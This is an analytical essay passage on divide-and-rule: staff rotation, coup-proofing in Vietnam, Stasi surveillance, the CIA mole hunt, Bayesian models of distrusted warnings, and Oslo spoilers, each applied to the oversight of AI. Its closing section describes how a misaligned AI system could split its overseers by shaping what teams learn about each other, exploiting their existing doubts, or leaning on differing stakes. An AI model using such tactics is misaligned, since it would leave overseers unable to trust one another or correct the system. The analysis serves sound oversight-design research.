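Rotation cut the average bribe by 44% and harmful decisions by 67%. In fixed pairs, firms offered 3.43 talers more after a favour than after an honest decision. Under rotation the difference was 1.20 talers, since the firm usually faced a different official in the next round. Officials also returned fewer favours under rotation, even when they had received an offer.

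Two later experiments support the effect on officials. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* reports that bribed officials in both countries did fewer favours for strangers than for regular partners. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), the officials had committed themselves to reciprocating bribes. Firms were as likely to offer a bribe with rotation as without it, but officials accepted fewer bribes under rotation and made fewer harmful decisions.

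Abbink's design tests rotation under the most favorable conditions, because no real office can send a firm to a randomly chosen, anonymous official every time. It also leaves out the costs of rotation. Officials who move need more training, because they have to learn a new job each time, and they need a wider range of skills, which may require higher pay. The effect on performance is less clear, since Baturo and Olar cite research in financial services that associates job rotation with better performance.

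Rotation might also weaken honest cooperation, which, like bribery, can depend on repeated dealings. Abbink reviews experiments in which people decide how much to pay into a common fund. In several, members of stable groups gave more than strangers did, but in one strangers gave more, and in another there was no difference.

For overseers of AI, this loss could be serious, because they learn from long acquaintance whose reports they can rely on. If a tester whom a regulator has dealt with for three years is replaced, the regulator has to judge the successor's first warning without any such record. Rotation is still useful because a reviewer who works beside the same developers for years may come to share their view of the product, and moving the reviewer to another product limits that. A company could reduce the loss by rotating reviewers between products while keeping the same people in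 contact with regulators, and by staggering the moves. If six reviewers each serve three years and one leaves every six months, the team always includes someone with at least two and a half years' experience.

It also matters who decides when a reviewer moves. Mobutu's officials held their posts only as long as he wished, which gave him much of his power over them. Managers who could move reviewers at will could break up a team that was about to report a fault and present this as routine rotation. A schedule fixed in advance would make that harder, provided the managers could not dismiss the reviewers instead.

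## Restricting communication and spreading suspicion

Rotation breaks up groups of officers who have come to rely on one another. A ruler can also leave officers where they are and make it hard for them to talk. This makes a coup harder to plan, but it also weakens the army, because officers need to talk to plan battles too. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, argues that rulers with enemies abroad accept a weaker army because most of them fear a coup more than a war. A government usually has time to correct its mistakes in a provincial rebellion or a distant border war, but a leader who underestimates a coup rarely gets a second chance. Talmadge expects this fear to be strongest where institutions are weak and where soldiers have tried to seize power within living memory.

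### Four military practices

Talmadge compares armies by how they promote officers, train, give orders and handle information.

| Practice | Army organised to fight other armies | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise on merit, and poor performers lose their commands | Loyalty comes first, and proven skill in battle can harm a career |
| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for small and large units | Few exercises, with limits on live fire and on units training together, especially near the capital |
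| Command | Officers in the field make many decisions, under one clear chain of command | Leaders in the capital make most decisions, through overlapping or personal chains of command |
| Information | Units share information with one another and with political leaders | Units have little contact, informers watch the officers, and bad news goes unreported |

*Horizontal communication* is contact between units or institutions of similar rank that does not pass through a superior or an intermediary. A ruler who fears a coup restricts it and has informers watch for plots. The ruler then depends on what each unit reports to the capital, and a neighbouring commander who could correct a false report never sees it. These reports also become unreliable, because officers learn not to tell their superiors anything unwelcome.

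Talmadge and Quinlivan disagree about training. Quinlivan held that regimes protect themselves by making officers expert enough to see how risky a coup would be. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear a coup often limit their officers' skills, because a capable army is more dangerous to them. Exercises also give plotters an excuse to move troops and weapons towards the capital. Both could be right if a regime taught technical skills, such as flying or gunnery, but prevented large units from practising together. They conflict more directly over Iraq, which Quinlivan included among the regimes that trained officers well and Talmadge lists, for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, among those that put coup prevention first. Timing may explain part of the difference. Talmadge expects rulers to relax these restrictions when a foreign enemy becomes the greater danger, and Iraq's Republican Guard began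 to select for skill during the war with Iran.

### North and South Vietnam

Talmadge tested the argument on North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were poor, largely rural, authoritarian states that had recently been under French rule, and politicians interfered heavily in both armies. The two governments differed in how much they had to fear from their own officers.

In 1954 the head of South Vietnam's general staff boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Ngo Dinh Diem, the country's leader, survived that threat. He also survived an attempted coup in 1960 and the bombing of his palace by two pilots in 1962, but fell to a coup in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who became president after a series of military governments, had taken part in coup plots. North Vietnam had no history of coups, and many of its senior leaders held both party and military posts.

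Diem sent orders from the palace directly to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu also kept the airborne troops, marines and rangers under separate chains of command, so that if one force rebelled they could call on the others. These forces had trouble communicating and coordinating in battle. Competence did little for an officer's career and sometimes damaged it. The head of the American advisory mission complained in 1957 that officers who did their jobs well were being moved to other duties. After the 1963 coup, which the United States appeared to have endorsed, South Vietnam's leaders distrusted officers with close ties to Americans, who were often among the most capable. Training suffered, although the Americans made it a priority. In the first half of 1969, 66% of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training at all, and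 only 4% did a month or more.

Diem's brother led a secret party, the Can Lao, which placed informers in the defence ministry and on the staffs of senior commanders. Some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs. The party disbanded after Diem's fall, but Thieu's government continued to watch officers closely and banned even informal communication among them.

North Vietnamese units, by contrast, could communicate directly with one another, and their soldiers held meetings to discuss recent mistakes. Talmadge found no sign that the leadership punished people for reporting problems. Some of this evidence comes from the army's official history, which is not a neutral source, though Talmadge also draws on captured documents and the work of Western historians. North Vietnam was a police state, and its security services watched officers too, but they mainly looked for popular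 unrest, foreign influence and moderates in the party leadership. An army can evidently tolerate a good deal of surveillance if its units remain free to talk to one another and its officers can report bad news safely.

### The cost in battle

*Explaining Military Effectiveness* (Talmadge, 2011), a doctoral dissertation, examines six major battles and campaigns between 1963 and 1975, chosen because American forces played little or no part in them. Most South Vietnamese units performed poorly despite extensive American aid. The main exception was the 1st Division, which fought about as well as North Vietnamese units.

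The 1st Division was stationed near the northern border, where the danger of invasion was high and the troops were too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave its command to Ngo Quang Truong, an officer with little interest in politics and a strong combat record. Truong chose battalion commanders for their ability and held regular, realistic exercises. The division shows that South Vietnamese troops could fight well when their leaders let them. It is weaker evidence about the effects of restricting communication, because the best-documented changes were to promotion and training.

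During the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, General Do Cao Tri bypassed the politically appointed division commanders and their staffs by forming task forces under colonels he chose himself. The task forces sometimes fought well, and his decision to form them suggests that he saw the usual command arrangements as an obstacle.

Other cases fit the theory less well. In September 1962 the 7th Division trapped a North Vietnamese-backed force southwest of Saigon and killed at least 100 of its members, with only three of its own soldiers wounded. Four months later, units from the same division performed badly at Ap Bac. Talmadge attributes the earlier success to surprise and to overwhelming numbers and firepower. In April 1975 the 18th Division and some provincial troops held the town of Xuan Loc for eleven days against an entire North Vietnamese corps. Talmadge admits that the theory has difficulty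 explaining this performance.

The evidence that the four practices together do harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that any one of them does so separately. Talmadge also treats the practices as a group in the dissertation's other comparison, of Iran and Iraq, which is also in the book *The Dictator's Army* (2015). These comparisons don't show that the practices prevent coups, since Diem adopted all four and was still overthrown.

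### Informers and trust in East Germany

Diem's informers made generals wary of their own staffs while he was in power. Researchers can use East Germany to study whether such distrust outlasts the regime that caused it. Its secret police, the Stasi, recruited many ordinary people to report on those around them, and more heavily in some areas than in others. Researchers can therefore compare how much people in these areas trusted one another after the state ended with German reunification in 1990.

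Simply comparing places with more and fewer informers could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the government. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, addressed this with a border discontinuity design, which compares places on either side of an administrative border. Neighbouring places tend to be similar in most respects, so a jump in the number of informers at the border can help to isolate the effect of surveillance. They combined this with instrumental variables, a method that uses only the variation in informers that came from how the Stasi was organised, not from what local people were like.

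Lichter and colleagues found that a higher density of Stasi informers led to persistently lower trust in other people and in institutions after reunification. It also led to lower incomes, less self-employment and a higher risk of unemployment. They call these effects substantial and long-lasting. An earlier version of the study, *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2016), compared counties with different numbers of informers in the 1980s. It found less social activity where surveillance had been heavier, and economic damage that continued through the 1990s and 2000s.

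This is better evidence of cause than the Vietnamese comparison, but it concerns whole communities. Colleagues in a review team may regain trust faster because they can check one another's work. Ending the surveillance did not restore trust in East Germany, though some of the lasting distrust may have come from what people later learned about their neighbours, and not just from fear at the time.

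### The CIA's search for Soviet moles

The governments of South Vietnam and East Germany employed the informers. At the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), an effort to protect the agency led to similar suspicion. James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence, which detects and defeats foreign spies, from 1954 to 1974. According to *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011), an article in the agency's own journal, he came to believe that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had placed agents high in the CIA and controlled almost every Soviet source who offered to help the agency.

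Angleton had reasons to take deception seriously. In the 1920s, Soviet intelligence had controlled a supposedly anti-Soviet group, the Trust, and used it to trap real opponents. Communist Poland did the same from 1948 to 1952 with a resistance organisation that Britain and the United States supported. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who often met Angleton in Washington, turned out to be a Soviet spy and fled to Moscow in 1963.

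Anatoliy Golitsyn, a mid-level KGB officer, defected in Finland in December 1961. At first he knew of one Soviet agent connected with the CIA, a man in Germany code-named Sasha, and he ruled out any agent as senior as the head of a country desk. His claims grew after he began demanding access to the agency's files. By 1963 he was telling the CIA's director that the split between China and the Soviet Union was staged and that Harold Wilson, soon to be Britain's prime minister, was a KGB agent. In October 1964 he named five CIA employees as Soviet agents and said there could be thirty.

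Angleton and Golitsyn reasoned roughly as follows:

1. In 1959 the head of the KGB had announced a programme of disinformation against the West.
2. A large deception works only if the deceiver can find out whether the victim believes it. During the Second World War, Britain had fed false reports to Germany through captured agents and checked the results by reading German messages.
3. The KGB would need a similar source of feedback, and agents inside the CIA could provide it.
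4. The CIA must therefore contain Soviet agents, and the only open question was who they were.

The fourth step assumes that the KGB was already running a successful deception on this scale, which was what the investigators needed to prove. Except for Sasha, Golitsyn inferred his leads to agents inside the CIA from his general knowledge of KGB methods and from CIA files.

The first innocent victim was Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany. Golitsyn remembered that Sasha's surname began with K and ended in "ski". When officials showed him a list of staff with Slavic names, he picked out Klibanski, Karlow's birth name. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded in 1963 that Karlow was not Sasha, but the CIA still pressed him to resign, reportedly at Angleton's urging. The following year, new information identified Sasha as Igor Orlov, a former contract agent who had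 already left.

The CIA and the FBI began a joint investigation in November 1964, but the FBI withdrew three months later. It agreed with Golitsyn only about Orlov. The career of Richard Kovich, another officer Golitsyn had named, stalled although the FBI found no basis for an investigation. Congress later passed special acts to compensate Karlow and Kovich's family. Investigators reviewed the files of scores of other officers.

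The suspicion also damaged intelligence work. If the CIA was full of Soviet agents, they would expose any Soviet official it recruited, and the KGB would take control of that person. On this view, a successful recruitment was a reason for doubt. Angleton came to distrust even Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel whose information had helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Veterans said that operations against the Soviet Union were paralysed, but some continued. The CIA kept working with another colonel, Dimitri Polyakov, who became one of its most productive Soviet sources while Angleton insisted that he was a plant.

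Officials outside Angleton's staff also feared deception. In November 1963 a former KGB officer, Alexandr Cherepanov, gave an American couple in Moscow 103 pages of copied or summarised KGB papers to take to the US embassy. The diplomat in charge suspected a trap and had the papers returned to the Soviet government, though the CIA's station chief photocopied them first. According to a later defector, the Soviet authorities arrested Cherepanov and executed him. A CIA review eventually concluded that he had been genuine.

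### The detention of Yuriy Nosenko

That later defector was Yuriy Nosenko, a KGB officer who first approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He needed money to replace funds he had lost, and in return he gave information that identified a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. A cable after the meeting reported that he had proved he was genuine. But Angleton had Nosenko's information passed to Golitsyn, who soon suggested that the KGB had sent Nosenko to draw attention away from Golitsyn's own leads.

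Nosenko defected in January 1964, two months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said he had handled the KGB's case on the accused assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, while Oswald lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. If Nosenko was lying, the Soviet government might have been hiding its involvement in the murder. The CIA's leaders approved isolating and interrogating him, which went on for more than three years. He was almost completely alone for over two of those years.

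The first lie-detector examiner heard beforehand that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The examiner accused him of lying in every answer. Later reviews of the charts found no sign of deception in his answers to several important questions. Nosenko had lied about his rank and some other minor matters, but some of his other supposed lies came from poor translation.

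In October 1967 the agency transferred him to its Office of Security, which ended the solitary confinement and questioned him again. A year later, both that office and the FBI had concluded that he was genuine, though Angleton never accepted this. The defector had supplied information about some 2,000 KGB officers and 300 of the KGB's agents or contacts.

Royden's account draws largely on studies that senior CIA officers wrote after Angleton's forced retirement, so it mostly reflects the winning side's view. Tennent Bagley, one of the officers who had handled Nosenko, disputed part of the story in a 2007 book. The Los Angeles Times' *KGB agent defected, then was imprisoned three years by the U.S* (2008) still described the affair as immensely controversial when Nosenko died, and The Washington Times (2023) reported on newly released files about the dispute, including interviews with Angleton.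 The case for clearing the accused CIA officers is stronger than any single account of the two defectors, because the FBI examined the accusations separately and rejected nearly all of them.

Angleton was right that an intelligence service could contain spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI later betrayed Polyakov, whom the Soviet authorities executed. But because Angleton's theory made almost every source a suspect, the agency could not use it to tell which ones the KGB controlled.

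### The supposed German forgery of 1937

In a well-known story from the Soviet Union, an outside enemy deliberately creates such suspicion. In 1937 Joseph Stalin began a purge of his army's leadership and had Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky shot. According to the story, German intelligence had forged evidence that Tukhachevsky was conspiring with German generals, and Stalin believed it.

Spartacus Educational's *Mikhail Tukhachevsky* reproduces a detailed account of a 32-page dossier, with Tukhachevsky's signature taken from a 1926 agreement on technical help for the Soviet air force and the German generals' signatures taken from bank cheques. Hitler supposedly approved the operation in early May. The historian Roy Medvedev believed the forgery took place but did not think it was the main cause of the purge.

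Many historians now reject the story altogether. Military History Now's *The Great Terror* (2015) explains that the memoirs that once supported it have proved inaccurate, and that no confirmation emerged when Russian archives partly opened in the early 1990s. Stalin also never mentioned a dossier when he described the alleged plot to the wider army at important military meetings in 1937 and 1938, though he would have had little reason to leave out his best evidence.

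The purge itself was real, and Talmadge places the Soviet army of 1937 to 1941 among those that put coup prevention ahead of fighting ability. The purge is therefore poor evidence that an outsider can turn a government against its own officers with a forged file, and better evidence that a regime can do so unaided and that people may later attribute the result to a clever enemy. Anyone investigating a quarrel between an AI system's overseers could make a similar mistake by assuming that the system must have caused it.

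### Why suspicion was hard to dispel

Nosenko could do little to prove his honesty, because Angleton's theory could explain away any evidence in his favour. Under this theory, any valuable information he gave was a KGB sacrifice to make him believable, and any other Soviet source who confirmed that he was genuine was also a plant. The Office of Security made progress by concentrating on claims it could check, such as where he had worked and whether the people he identified were spies. Stalin's officers had no comparable way to test the plot that Stalin described to them.

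Sources were also difficult to compare. Angleton's staff could read the files of the CIA's Soviet division, but the division could not see what his staff was doing. Golitsyn received both Nosenko's information and the agency's personnel files, so when he denounced Nosenko or named a suspect, he was partly interpreting material that the CIA had given him. Angleton treated Golitsyn's claims as independent confirmation. In South Vietnam, the ban on informal contact between officers would similarly have made it hard for them to find out whether a rumour about a colleague had more than one source.

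People who defended the accused or obstructed the accuser risked becoming suspects. David Murphy, the head of the Soviet division, had accepted much of Angleton's theory and distrusted Nosenko. Golitsyn nevertheless suspected Murphy, apparently in part because Murphy had refused him some files. The FBI saw no reason to investigate Murphy in 1965, and Angleton's own staff cleared him in 1970, but Angleton continued to distrust him. Golitsyn also came to suspect the station chief who had copied Cherepanov's papers.

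Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, defended Nosenko in a 31-page paper in December 1965. Murphy rejected it. In April 1967 McCoy went over Murphy's head and wrote to the CIA's director, which may have helped bring about Nosenko's transfer six months later. Even though McCoy had made a detailed case and could write directly to the director, nearly two years passed between his paper and the transfer.

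A company that used an AI system to search its employees' messages for signs of disloyalty could put that system in Golitsyn's position, making the accusations and also selecting the evidence for them. If a reviewer objected, the system might flag that reviewer next. Before acting against anyone, the company would need some evidence that had not passed through the system.

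## How distrust stops a true warning from leading to action

During the CIA's mole hunt, suspicion kept Leonard McCoy's detailed defence of a defector from having much effect for nearly two years. A true warning can fail in the same way even when everyone involved reasons well.

### One warning and two possible senders

Suppose that 10% of a company's AI systems have a dangerous fault. A reviewer examines every system and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 systems, the reviewer flags 90 of the 100 faulty ones and 45 of the 900 sound ones. A flagged system therefore has a 67% chance of being faulty (90 out of 135), so managers will pause it if their rule is to pause any system that is more likely faulty than not.

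Now suppose the managers think the reviewer is equally likely to be a rival who wants the product to fail and flags half of all systems regardless of the evidence. If each kind of reviewer examined 1,000 systems, together they would flag 140 faulty systems and 495 sound ones. The same flag now means only a 22% chance of a fault, so the managers leave the system running.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the result for any level of trust. If *t* is the probability that the reviewer is honest and competent, then

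P(fault | flag) = 0.1(0.5 + 0.4t) / [0.1(0.5 + 0.4t) + 0.9(0.5 − 0.45t)].

| Trust in the reviewer | Probability of a fault after a flag |
|---|---|
| 100% | 67% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 75% | 35% |
| 50% | 22% |
| 0% | 10% |

The managers will pause the system only if their trust is at least about 90%. A small suspicion can stop them because a rival would raise far more flags than an honest reviewer, so this flag could easily have come from a rival even if they think a rival is unlikely. Suspicion matters less if they expect a rival to raise fewer flags. If they thought a rival would flag only 10% of systems, a flag would still mean a 43% chance of a fault at 50% trust.

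These managers are mistaken only about the person who sent this warning. Nobody has deceived them about the AI system. They know how common faults are and how accurate an honest reviewer is, and they may have met enough self-serving reviewers to justify their doubts.

The flag also lowers managers' trust in the reviewer. An honest reviewer flags 13.5% of all systems and a rival flags 50%, so managers who start out 50% sure that a reviewer is honest are only 21% sure after one flag, but 63% sure if the reviewer passes the system. Reviewers who want to keep their managers' confidence therefore have a reason to stay quiet. Even managers who start out 90% sure are only 71% sure after one flag. If the same reviewer then flagged a different system before anyone had checked the first flag, those managers would put the chance of a fault at 32%.

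The managers could also act on weaker evidence. If pausing a sound system does harm *C* and leaving a faulty one running does harm *H*, they should pause whenever the probability of a fault exceeds *C*/(*C* + *H*). The 50% rule makes sense only if the two harms are equal. If a missed fault is four times as harmful as a needless pause, the threshold falls to 20% and the distrusted warning leads to a pause. But if the reviewer really is a rival, the company will then pause half of its sound systems.

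### Doubt about how others will respond

Some decisions need two overseers to act together, so each has to predict what the other will do as well as judge the warning. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025), a paper on the game theory of conflict, distinguishes three problems that can arise, using ancient Athens and Sparta as an example. Sparta might not know whether Athens' leaders wanted to dominate the Peloponnese (mistrust). It might see an aggressive move by a junior Athenian commander and think the leaders had ordered it (misperception). Or Athens might enlarge its navy in the belief that Sparta would see this as nothing new, when Sparta felt threatened (misunderstanding).

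Mistrust alone can cause a conflict that neither side wants. In the security dilemma, a standard model of this problem, each side prefers peace but fears that the other will attack whatever happens. If both sides are afraid enough, both attack.

Two AI companies considering a joint pause could face a similar problem. Suppose each company would gain 4 if both paused, lose 6 if it paused alone, and gain or lose nothing if it didn't pause. Each should then pause only if it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to pause. If each thinks the other is 50% likely to be willing, neither pauses, even if both are willing.

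Even when the companies trust each other more, misunderstanding can stop them from pausing. Suppose each is 80% sure that the other is willing to pause, but only 70% sure that a willing competitor trusts it enough to pause first. Each then puts the chance that the other will pause at 56%, just under what it needs to pause itself. The companies could overcome this doubt by telling each other how much they trust one another, provided each believed the answer.

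### Spoilers in peace negotiations

A third party can exploit such doubts. A *spoiler* gains when two others fail to cooperate, and acts to make them fail. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) models extremists who attack while a government is making peace with moderate leaders on the extremists' side. The government is unsure whether the moderates mean to keep the agreement. It also cannot easily see how hard they are trying to restrain the extremists, so it judges them mainly by whether attacks occur (Kydd and Walter, *The Strategies of Terrorism*, 2006).

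The sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The government and the moderates reach an agreement that leaves the government more vulnerable, for instance because it gives up territory.
2. Moderates who want peace try to suppress the extremists. Moderates who plan to break the agreement later do not.
3. The extremists attempt an attack, which may or may not get through.
4. The government revises its trust in the moderates and either carries out the agreement or abandons it.

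Suppose an attack gets through with probability *a* if the moderates are trustworthy and with a higher probability *b* if they are not. If the government's trust in them was *t*, then after an attack it is

t′ = ta / [ta + (1 − t)b].

An attack reduces the government's trust in the moderates more if the government thinks they are strong. Strong moderates could stop most attacks if they wanted to, so an attack suggests that they didn't want to. Weak moderates would fail to stop many attacks even if they tried. The numbers below are invented to show the difference.

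| | Chance of an attack if the moderates are trustworthy | Chance if they are not | Trust before | Trust after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong moderates | 20% | 80% | 60% | 27% |
| Weak moderates | 70% | 80% | 60% | 57% |

If the government needs at least 50% trust to continue, the attack ends the agreement with the strong moderates but not with the weak ones. *Sabotaging the Peace* also concludes that extremists are most likely to succeed when the other side believes the moderates are strong.

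Spoiling also requires some existing doubt. A government that was certain it could trust the moderates would not change its mind after an attack, because the formula leaves *t* at 100%. With the strong moderates in the table, one attack wrecks the agreement only if trust starts between 50% and 80%. Below 50% the government would not have gone ahead anyway, and above 80% the agreement survives. A series of attacks can do more, since two in a row would reduce trust from 90% to 36%. But spoilers take a risk, because if strong moderates stop the attack, the government's trust rises from 60% to 86%.

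The extremists do not need anyone to believe them. Even if the government knows exactly who carried out the attack and why, it still learns something about the moderates from their failure to prevent it.

### Attacks during the Oslo peace process

Kydd and Walter applied the model to the agreements that Israel began making in 1993 with the Palestine Liberation Organisation (PLO), led by Yasser Arafat. Hamas, a rival Palestinian group, opposed the agreements and concentrated its attacks between 1993 and 2001 around six political events.

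| Attacks | Event | Israeli view of Arafat | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 1993 | First Oslo accord | Unable to stop every attack | Both sides began to carry out the accord |
| April 1994 | Cairo agreement | Unable to control terrorism, according to most Israelis | The two sides signed in May |
| October 1994 | Peace treaty between Israel and Jordan | Weak, and losing Palestinian support | The treaty went ahead |
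| February–March 1996 | Israeli election in May | Strong, after winning 88% of the Palestinian vote | Support for the peace process fell and the governing Labor party lost |
| July–October 1998 | Wye agreement | Making more effort against Hamas | The two sides signed |
| From December 2000 | Israeli election in February 2001 | In control, but less trustworthy | Labor lost again |

The contrast between 1993 and 1996 fits the model best. Before the first accord, 75% of Israelis expected violence to increase, although most supported the accord, so they learned little about Arafat's intentions from the attacks that autumn. After his election victory in January 1996, many Israelis concluded that he could act against Hamas and was choosing not to. The new prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu of the more hard-line Likud party, delayed the steps Israel had already agreed to.

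Strength alone does not explain the results, since Arafat was still in charge in 1998 and ten attacks failed to prevent the Wye agreement. Kydd and Walter point to Arafat's increased efforts against Hamas and the recovery of Israeli support for peace. The terms also gave Israel some protection, because it did not have to withdraw from territory until the Palestinians had met security conditions, which the CIA would monitor.

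These cases are less conclusive than the table suggests. There are only six, all from one conflict, and several things changed between the failures and the success. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995, so the government facing the 1996 attacks had a different leader. Those attacks were also far deadlier than the ones in 1993, and might have turned voters against the peace process whatever they thought of Arafat.

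Hamas may also have had other motives. Some observers saw the 1996 attacks as revenge for Israel's killing of a Hamas bomb-maker. Kydd and Walter counter with research that found the Palestinian side did not generally respond in kind to Israeli actions. But that research covered only 1991 to 1995 and treated Hamas and the PLO as a single actor, so it is weak evidence about why Hamas attacked in 1996.

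Competition for Palestinian support is another possible motive. Groups that want to lead the same population sometimes use violence to prove their commitment. Kydd and Walter call this outbidding in a later article, with Hamas and Arafat's party, Fatah, as the classic case. *Tug of War*, by Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, fits a model of this rivalry to data on Palestinian opinion and finds that competition could also discourage violence, so it cannot explain every wave of attacks. The timing of the attacks around agreements and elections supports the spoiling account, but an attack meant to impress Palestinians could have damaged Israeli trust just as much.

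A safety incident could affect trust among AI overseers the way an attack does in the model. Suppose a company has promised a regulator that it will control a system, and the system then causes harm. A regulator who thinks nobody can reliably control such systems will learn little about the company's honesty, but one who thinks the company has excellent controls may conclude that it chose not to use them. A company that overstates how well its safeguards work therefore makes others more likely to mistake its honest failures for bad faith. Publishing realistic failure rates in advance and letting the regulator see its precautions would protect it better.

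### Paying off one group

Cooperation can fail even when people trust one another completely. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) argue that rulers who plunder their countries can stay in power even when most people would gain from removing them. They can defeat a challenge by paying off one of the groups whose support the challenge needs.

In a simplified version of the model, a ruler taxes two groups that can remove him only by acting together. If the first group proposes removing him, the ruler threatens it with a punitive tax and offers the proceeds to the second group. The second group then compares the offer with what it would gain from a better government.

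Suppose the second group would gain 10 a year, starting next year, if the ruler fell. If it values each year's income at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the whole gain is worth

10d / (1 − d).

A short-sighted group with *d* = 0.5 values the gain at 10, and a patient one with *d* = 0.9 values it at 90. A ruler who can offer 50 will win over the short-sighted group but not the patient one. The same offer will win over any group whose *d* is below about 0.83.

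If the first group expects the second to accept the ruler's payment, it will not propose anything, because doing so would only bring the punitive tax on itself. The ruler then stays in power without paying anyone. An investigator would find no payments, even though the threat of them kept the ruler there.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that weak institutions make this strategy possible because they leave the ruler free to tax one group heavily and reward another. The strategy is also easier when the ruler has money from foreign aid or natural resources, and when opponents are short-sighted. One of their examples is Mobutu, who kept his officials loyal partly through the hope of another lucrative post. Such cases show that a ruler could have survived this way, but it is hard to establish that any ruler did, because the decisive payments may never be made.

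Similarly, a head of product at an AI company who wants to avoid a pause might let it be known that the deployment team will receive part of the testers' budget if it opposes one. The deployment team could fully believe the testers' report and still accept the offer. Expecting this, the testers might not ask for a pause at all, and outsiders would see no dispute about safety.

To solve this problem, the company would have to limit what any one manager can take from a team that raises an alarm or give to a team that ignores it. Better information about the fault would not solve it, because the obstacle is what one party expects to gain or lose. The presidential guards in De Bruin's research likewise resisted coups because they stood to lose from them.

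### When unity helps and when it doesn't

If distrust and payoffs both keep overseers apart, it is tempting to conclude that they should always unite. But in Park and Tegmark's model of a social movement against the replacement of workers by AI, unity helps against a strong opponent and can hurt against a weak one. The rules for single battles explain why. If the movement has *m* parts, the opponent has *n*, and *s* is the opponent's relative strength, the movement wins each battle with probability

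p = 1 / (1 + sm/n).

It wins the conflict once it has won *n* more battles than it has lost, and loses once it has lost *m* more than it has won. The earlier formula for q(m), its overall chance of winning, follows from these rules.

In this model, splitting a movement weakens each part, making it more likely to lose a battle, but the opponent has to win more battles to beat the whole movement. This trade-off is easiest to see when the opponent is undivided (*n* = 1).

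| | Chance of winning one battle | Chance of winning the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Strong opponent (s = 2), one united group | 33% | 33% |
| Strong opponent (s = 2), three groups | 14% | 17% |
| Weak opponent (s = 0.2), one united group | 83% | 83% |
| Weak opponent (s = 0.2), three groups | 63% | 90% |

A united group fights one decisive battle, while three separate groups can lose the first battle and still recover. They rarely recover against the strong opponent, so splitting halves their chances of winning. Against the weak one, each group has a good chance of winning alone, and the extra attempts more than make up for its smaller size. The two arrangements do equally well at *s* = 1/3, where each wins 75% of the time, so unity can be better even when the opponent is weaker than the movement.

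In one version, Park and Tegmark also vary how much luck matters relative to strength. If every battle is a coin toss, a united group wins half the time and three groups win 75% of the time, no matter how strong the opponent is. But if the stronger side nearly always wins a battle, splitting is disastrous against a strong opponent.

The model simplifies a great deal. It divides each side's strength equally among its parts, and a defeat uses up none of that strength. The parts fight one at a time and cannot help each other. Uniting requires every member's consent, but the model leaves out members' doubts about one another's honesty. Despite the paper's title, the opponent in the equations does nothing to divide the movement. Park and Tegmark discuss efforts to divide a movement separately, using historical examples and public statements by AI industry leaders. They acknowledge that the statements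 do not prove an intent to divide.

In one of the historical examples, about 36,000 British troops attacked and defeated 150,000 Italians in Egypt and Libya during the Second World War. The Italians' defensive positions were too far apart to support one another. Park and Tegmark chose their historical cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases cannot show how often a divided side wins.

Splitting helps against a weak opponent because it gives several separate chances to succeed. Overseers have such chances if any one of them can find a fault and stop the system alone. But if several must agree before they can act, each additional overseer is another who might refuse, and the 90% in the table doesn't measure whether they would manage to act.

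## Where the comparison between a ruler and an AI holds and where it fails

Autocrats, extremists, misaligned AI systems and states facing a hostile alliance can all gain when those able to stop them fail to act together, but they have different means of causing that failure. Political scientists call a state's attempt to break up an alliance against it a *wedge strategy*.

| Divider | Targets | Source of power | Cost to the divider |
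|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Army officers and security chiefs | Appoints, pays, moves and punishes them | A weaker army and resentful officers |
| Spoiler in a peace process | A government and the moderates negotiating with it | Can carry out attacks that make the government doubt the moderates | Retaliation, and more trust between the targets if an attack fails |
| State facing an alliance | The alliance's members | Can make concessions to one of them | Whatever it concedes |
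| Misaligned AI system | Its overseers | Affects what they learn about the system and one another | Restriction or replacement if they find out |

### Which tools carry over

A ruler can set officers against one another because they all take his orders. An AI system has no such authority over its overseers. It cannot create a rival review team or transfer a tester, so counterbalancing and rotation don't carry over directly. Managers might ask it for advice about staffing, but they would still make the decision and could ask someone else.

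Influence over information is more likely to carry over from a ruler to an AI, because it requires no rank. If two teams use the same AI system to summarise each other's reports, the system affects what each team thinks of the other. A ruler has to forbid officers to talk to each other, whereas these teams would have chosen to rely on the system's summaries. How far the system could lower the teams' trust in each other depends on how persuasive such systems are.

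An AI resembles a spoiler in a peace process more than a ruler, because neither the AI nor the spoiler has authority over the parties it divides, and both work through doubts those parties already have. But Hamas, which opposed the Oslo agreements openly, could keep attacking after everyone knew its aims, while a misaligned AI might not survive discovery.

Wedge strategies also work without authority. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies most likely to matter offer concessions to some opponents to isolate the others, as Germany did with the Soviet Union in 1939. An AI system has no territory to offer, but it may be worth much more to some overseers than to others. A product team benefits when a capable system stays in use, while a testing team gains little. The product team therefore has more to lose from a pause, even if the system has no plan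 to divide the teams.

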